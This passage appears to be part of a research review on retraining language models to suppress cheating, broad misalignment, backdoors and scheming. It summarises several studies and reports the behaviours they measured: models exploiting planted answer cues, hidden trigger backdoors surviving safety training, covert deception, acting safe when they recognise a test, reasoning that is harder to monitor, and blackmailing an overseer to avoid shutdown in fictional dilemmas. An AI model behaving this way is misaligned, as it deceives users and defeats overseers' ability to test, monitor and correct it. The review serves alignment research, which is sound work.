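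$$A^{(i)} = \text{clip}\left(\frac{r^{(i)} - \mu}{\sigma},\, -c,\, c\right)$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the average and standard deviation of the scores from the same starting point, and $c$ limits the size of the result. If one of four continuations recovers from a bad beginning and scores +1 while the others score −1, the average is −0.5, so the successful continuation gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the others get about −0.6 each. A rare recovery therefore has a strong effect, and the easier starting point doesn't dilute it.

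A simpler method, Prefix-SFT, uses the same bad beginnings but no sampling. It follows each one with a fixed sentence in which the model changes course, and then with a good answer.

### Suppression before any retraining

The table gives each model's exploit rate and its accuracy on questions without cues, in percent. The Qwen columns are for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

| Method | GPT-OSS exploit rate | GPT-OSS accuracy | Qwen exploit rate | Qwen accuracy |
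|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26.1 | 57.5 | 19.8 | 53.8 |
| Cheating model | 70.3 | 45.5 | 71.9 | 46.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 44.7 | 56.8 | 0.6 | 39.5 |
| SFT | 5.9 | 57.2 | 3.9 | 47.4 |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4 | 56.8 | 4.7 | 47.0 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 56.1 | 74.8 | 25.1 |
| GRPO after SFT | 7.2 | 56.0 | 1.3 | 40.8 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 58.7 | 1.6 | 49.7 |

Gradient ascent seems to have worked best on Qwen, but the trained model got fewer than 1% of the questions with cues right, so it had lost the ability to answer them. GRPO alone failed on Qwen, apparently because too few of its samples were honest answers that training could reward. Adding a short round of SFT before GRPO solved this but lowered accuracy somewhat.

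Suppression might have changed only the final answer, so He and colleagues checked the reasoning in responses to 30 questions with cues. Among responses that ended with the right option, the reasoning still led to the planted one in 33% of those from the cheating model, but in no more than 7% after any of the suppression methods.

For the broadly misaligned model, SFT on the 500 general examples cut the misalignment rate from 29.5% to 3.8%, even though none of the examples mentioned insecure code. The good behavior must have generalized widely, perhaps because many harmful answers depend on a shared direction, as some other traits do.

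Penalizing harmful answers directly did much worse. After gradient ascent on answers that the judge had flagged, the misalignment rate was 32.1%, slightly higher than before. The average rating also fell from 66 to 52, and further training on insecure code then reduced the misalignment rate to 12.7%. The penalty probably made the model incoherent, and training on ordinary text of any kind helped to repair it. The result therefore doesn't clearly support the view that penalties on particular wordings miss the rest of a pattern.

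### What returned after retraining

He and colleagues then retrained the corrected models on the data that had first produced the misbehavior. After SFT had suppressed the misbehavior in GPT-OSS-20B, retraining on 2,000 examples brought the exploit rate back to 35.5% and the rate of broad misalignment back to 7.2%.

The first table shows the exploit rate for the cheating model, in percent.

| Method | Before retraining | 500 examples | 2,000 examples |
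|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 5.9 | 7.5 | 35.5 |
| Prefix-SFT | 8.4 | 9.5 | 35.4 |
| GRPO | 6.6 | 9.4 | 36.3 |
| PEARL | 2.0 | 5.8 | 21.8 |

The second table shows the misalignment rate for the broadly misaligned model. Its first row is for the original model, which had never trained on insecure code before this test.

| Method | Before retraining | 2,000 examples | 18,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
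| Original model | 1.5 | 13.3 | 26.5 |
| SFT | 3.8 | 7.2 | 14.8 |
| Prefix-SFT | 1.6 | 5.1 | 12.5 |
| GRPO after SFT | 3.2 | 4.3 | 6.3 |
| PEARL after SFT | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

PEARL was the most durable method in both experiments on GPT-OSS. On Qwen, SFT held up better than PEARL after 2,000 examples of cheating, possibly because SFT's training data targeted the cue directly.

GPT-4o-mini both supplied PEARL's reward and measured the resulting misalignment, so the trained model could have learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. But three other judges found at most 1.4% misalignment at any stage of retraining. PEARL also sampled up to three times as many answers as GRPO, which could have given it an advantage. In a comparison without the initial SFT, GRPO ended at 3.2% misalignment after 18,000 examples with its usual number of samples, and at 1.5% with as many as PEARL. PEARL ended at 0.1%,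 so the bad beginnings must have helped too.

Further training on 6,000 mathematics and coding examples that contained no cheating raised the SFT model's exploit rate from 5.9% to 11.1% and PEARL's from 2.0% to 4.1%. The same training hardly changed broad misalignment under most methods, and lowered it from 3.6% to 0.9% in the SFT model.

These results don't fit the simple idea that behaviors that can be worded in more ways are harder to train away. Cheating, which ends in a single letter, came back more strongly than harmful advice, both after retraining on the original data and after unrelated training.

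### Why the two rates aren't comparable

The figures of 35.5% and 7.2% measure different things from different starting points, so they don't show that the broad behavior was easier to suppress, either. The original GPT-OSS already had an exploit rate of 26.1% but a misalignment rate of only 1.5%.

Whether cheating returned more fully than broad misalignment after retraining depends on the baseline. Compared with the original model, the retrained models' exploit rate was 9.4 points closer to the cheating model's 70.3%, and their misalignment rate was 5.8 points closer to its 29.5%. Both changes are about a fifth of the distance between the original model and the cheating model. Measured from the rates just after suppression, retraining covered 46% of the distance for cheating and 13% for broad misalignment.

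The retraining data also differed. The cheating examples demonstrated exactly what the test measured, whereas the insecure code contained none of the harmful advice that the judge checked for. And 2,000 examples made up all of the original cheating data but only a third of the insecure code.

The 7.2% also doesn't show that hidden misalignment had resurfaced. The same 2,000 examples of insecure code raised the original model's misalignment rate to 13.3%, so the corrected model picked up the behavior more slowly than a model that had never had it. He and colleagues don't report an equivalent figure for cheating, so it is unclear how much of the 35.5% comes from old behavior returning and how much from new learning.

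The breadth of a trigger is separate from the variety of its wording, and even the narrow trigger took many forms. Some cues looked like grading code, others like metadata or system notes, and the claims from authorities alone combined 15 experts, 10 verbs and 10 closing remarks into 1,500 versions. The cheating model learned to respond to all of them with one planted letter. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to keep the trigger the same and vary only what the model writes in response.

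### Known and unknown triggers

An experiment on backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, comes close to this. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) planted up to eight backdoors in each of six models, each with its own trigger of three unusual words. For example, "Jugaad Utepils Sisu" made a model continue in French. Another trigger produced the exact sentence "MY NAME IS BOB", and a third produced a description of something bad. The triggers were equally narrow, but the outputs ranged from one fixed string to text on any subject.

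To remove a backdoor, the researchers trained the model on ordinary web text, inserting the trigger into 1% of the samples without changing the text that followed. They found that 20 updates were largely enough to suppress the targeted behavior. So when the trigger was known, a behavior with many possible wordings could be removed about as easily as a fixed sentence. The training taught the model what to write after the trigger, so the researchers didn't have to list the outputs to avoid. But every backdoor got the same 20 updates, so the experiment doesn't measure small differences in difficulty.

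Removing one backdoor often weakened others. In Llama-3.1-8B, training against the German backdoor or those that changed the text to upper or lower case also suppressed the French one. But two fixed sentences, "MY NAME IS BOB" and a similar one about Alice, still appeared almost every time after training removed other kinds of backdoor. A fixed string can therefore be easy to remove by training against it directly, yet persist through training against other backdoors. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the fixed sentences rely on a broader or more robust mechanism, though they present this only as a plausible explanation.

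When the researchers trained on the same kind of text without any triggers, all the backdoors kept working. A developer who doesn't know the trigger faces the same problem, because the behavior never appears in training to be corrected. Guessing the trigger is impractical, since three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 125 trillion sequences.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2024), which made this problem widely known, trained models with backdoors and then applied standard safety training. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behavior could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behavior. In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognize their triggers more precisely, so they seemed safe in tests while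 keeping the behavior.

With latent adversarial training, a later method, developers can train against a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The method disturbs a model's internal activations to bring out bad behavior, then trains the model to behave well despite the disturbance. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) tested it on five models with backdoors, using only a vague description of the unwanted response. DPO alone helped little or not at all, but adding latent adversarial training made it much more successful on all five models.

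A model can behave differently in tests even if nobody planted a trigger. If it deceives users only when nothing suggests it is being checked, that condition works as a trigger, and developers can't easily reproduce it in training.

### Training models not to scheme

This problem complicates one of the largest reported reductions in deceptive behavior. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes work with Apollo Research on scheming, in which a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others. Since a hidden aim is hard to observe, the researchers counted covert actions, which they define as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". The definition covers both the lie about the tests and the coding agent's omission of the failure.

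OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were trained to read a short set of principles and reason about them before acting. The first principle forbids covert actions and strategic deception. Others require the model to report violations and to refuse openly if it can't follow the principles. The model thus learns a general description of deceptive behavior instead of a list of forbidden sentences.

| Test | Before training | After training |
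|---|---|---|
| Covert actions, o3 | 13% | 0.4% |
| Covert actions, o4-mini | 8.7% | 0.3% |
| Deception in realistic ChatGPT conversations | 31.4% | 14.2% |

The tests for covert actions covered more than 180 environments, which other researchers had built separately from the training environments. A roughly thirtyfold reduction across such varied settings is strong evidence that training can suppress a broad pattern without covering all its forms. The reduction was much smaller in the ChatGPT conversations, where a model might claim to have improved a user's code when it hadn't. That test used a different measurement method, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

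The models also became more likely to recognize that they were being tested. When the researchers edited the models' written reasoning, adding remarks about being evaluated made covert actions rarer, and removing such remarks made them more common. Some of the improvement may therefore be limited to tests.

Suppose o3 never acts covertly when it recognizes a test, and acts covertly at a constant rate when it doesn't. Recognition alone could then cut the overall rate of covert action from 13% to 0.4% only if the share of tests o3 failed to recognize fell by about 97%. A smaller increase in recognition would explain only part of the drop. Both assumptions are simplifications, and this rough calculation can't rule out that the model learned to hide its covert actions better.

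OpenAI relied on the models' written reasoning to investigate their motives. Penalizing suspicious thoughts in that reasoning risks teaching a model to leave them out, which would make its motives harder to detect. Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative for other reasons. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

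### Training with reasons and training on similar cases

Training on a set of principles is one way to teach a model about a pattern that no list of examples can cover. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared this with training on cases that closely resembled the tests. The tests were fictional dilemmas in which a model could do something unethical to reach its goal. In one, it could blackmail the man overseeing its shutdown after learning that he was having an affair. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

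The table gives the share of test cases in which Claude Sonnet 4 behaved badly after fine-tuning on several sets of examples, averaged over the three dilemmas.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misaligned behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behavior with ethical reasoning | 30 million tokens | 3% |
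| The same kind, but more of them | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training the model on examples of it declining to act unethically in similar dilemmas helped only a little when the examples showed just the behavior. The examples that worked best also explained why the behavior was right, such as by weighing honesty and the rules against the goal.

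In the advice examples, a user faces the dilemma and the model only discusses what to do. These examples looked much less like the test, but they worked equally well with about 1/28 as much text. Their quality mattered a great deal. In the last preparation step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the rate of misaligned behavior was 19%.

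Training on similar dilemmas also made the test less informative, because it lowered the rate of blackmail without improving the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't trained on them. The two models differ in other ways too, so this comparison is only suggestive.

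Kutasov and colleagues think the original model behaved badly because its safety training consisted mostly of chats. In an unfamiliar dilemma, it may have treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted like an AI in science fiction. To change how models expect an AI to act, they trained them on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. Although none of this material was specifically about blackmail, training on a large enough set of it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In other experiments, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

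These methods demonstrate good behavior instead of penalizing bad behavior, so they don't measure how far a penalty generalizes. But they suggest that the content of the examples can matter more than how closely they match the test. A developer who wants to suppress a broad pattern of behavior may gain more from teaching the model why the behavior is wrong than from collecting examples of more of its forms.

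But the effects of training on documents don't always last. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, researchers trained a model on documents that portrayed AIs as either aligned or misaligned. The documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after training in reasoning. In more realistic chat and agent tests, the kind of documents used made little difference. The researchers present these as early results and think other versions of the method might work better.

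Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, is also cautious. He wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He has access to Anthropic's models, but this is his general assessment, not the result of a single experiment. It still carries some weight because he wrote it seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*.

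Some recent training methods have had wider success. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes and used the scores on public safety tests to improve the method. The best methods reduced the targeted behavior significantly, and the improvement extended to a test that the agents hadn't used, to audits with longer conversations, and to models up to 4.7 times as large. They also outperformed methods from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each.

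The agents could make this progress because public tests already existed for all ten problems. People who write a test for deception have to decide in advance what counts as a lie and how to establish what the model believes. Forms of deception outside that definition would not affect the scores or the choice of method.
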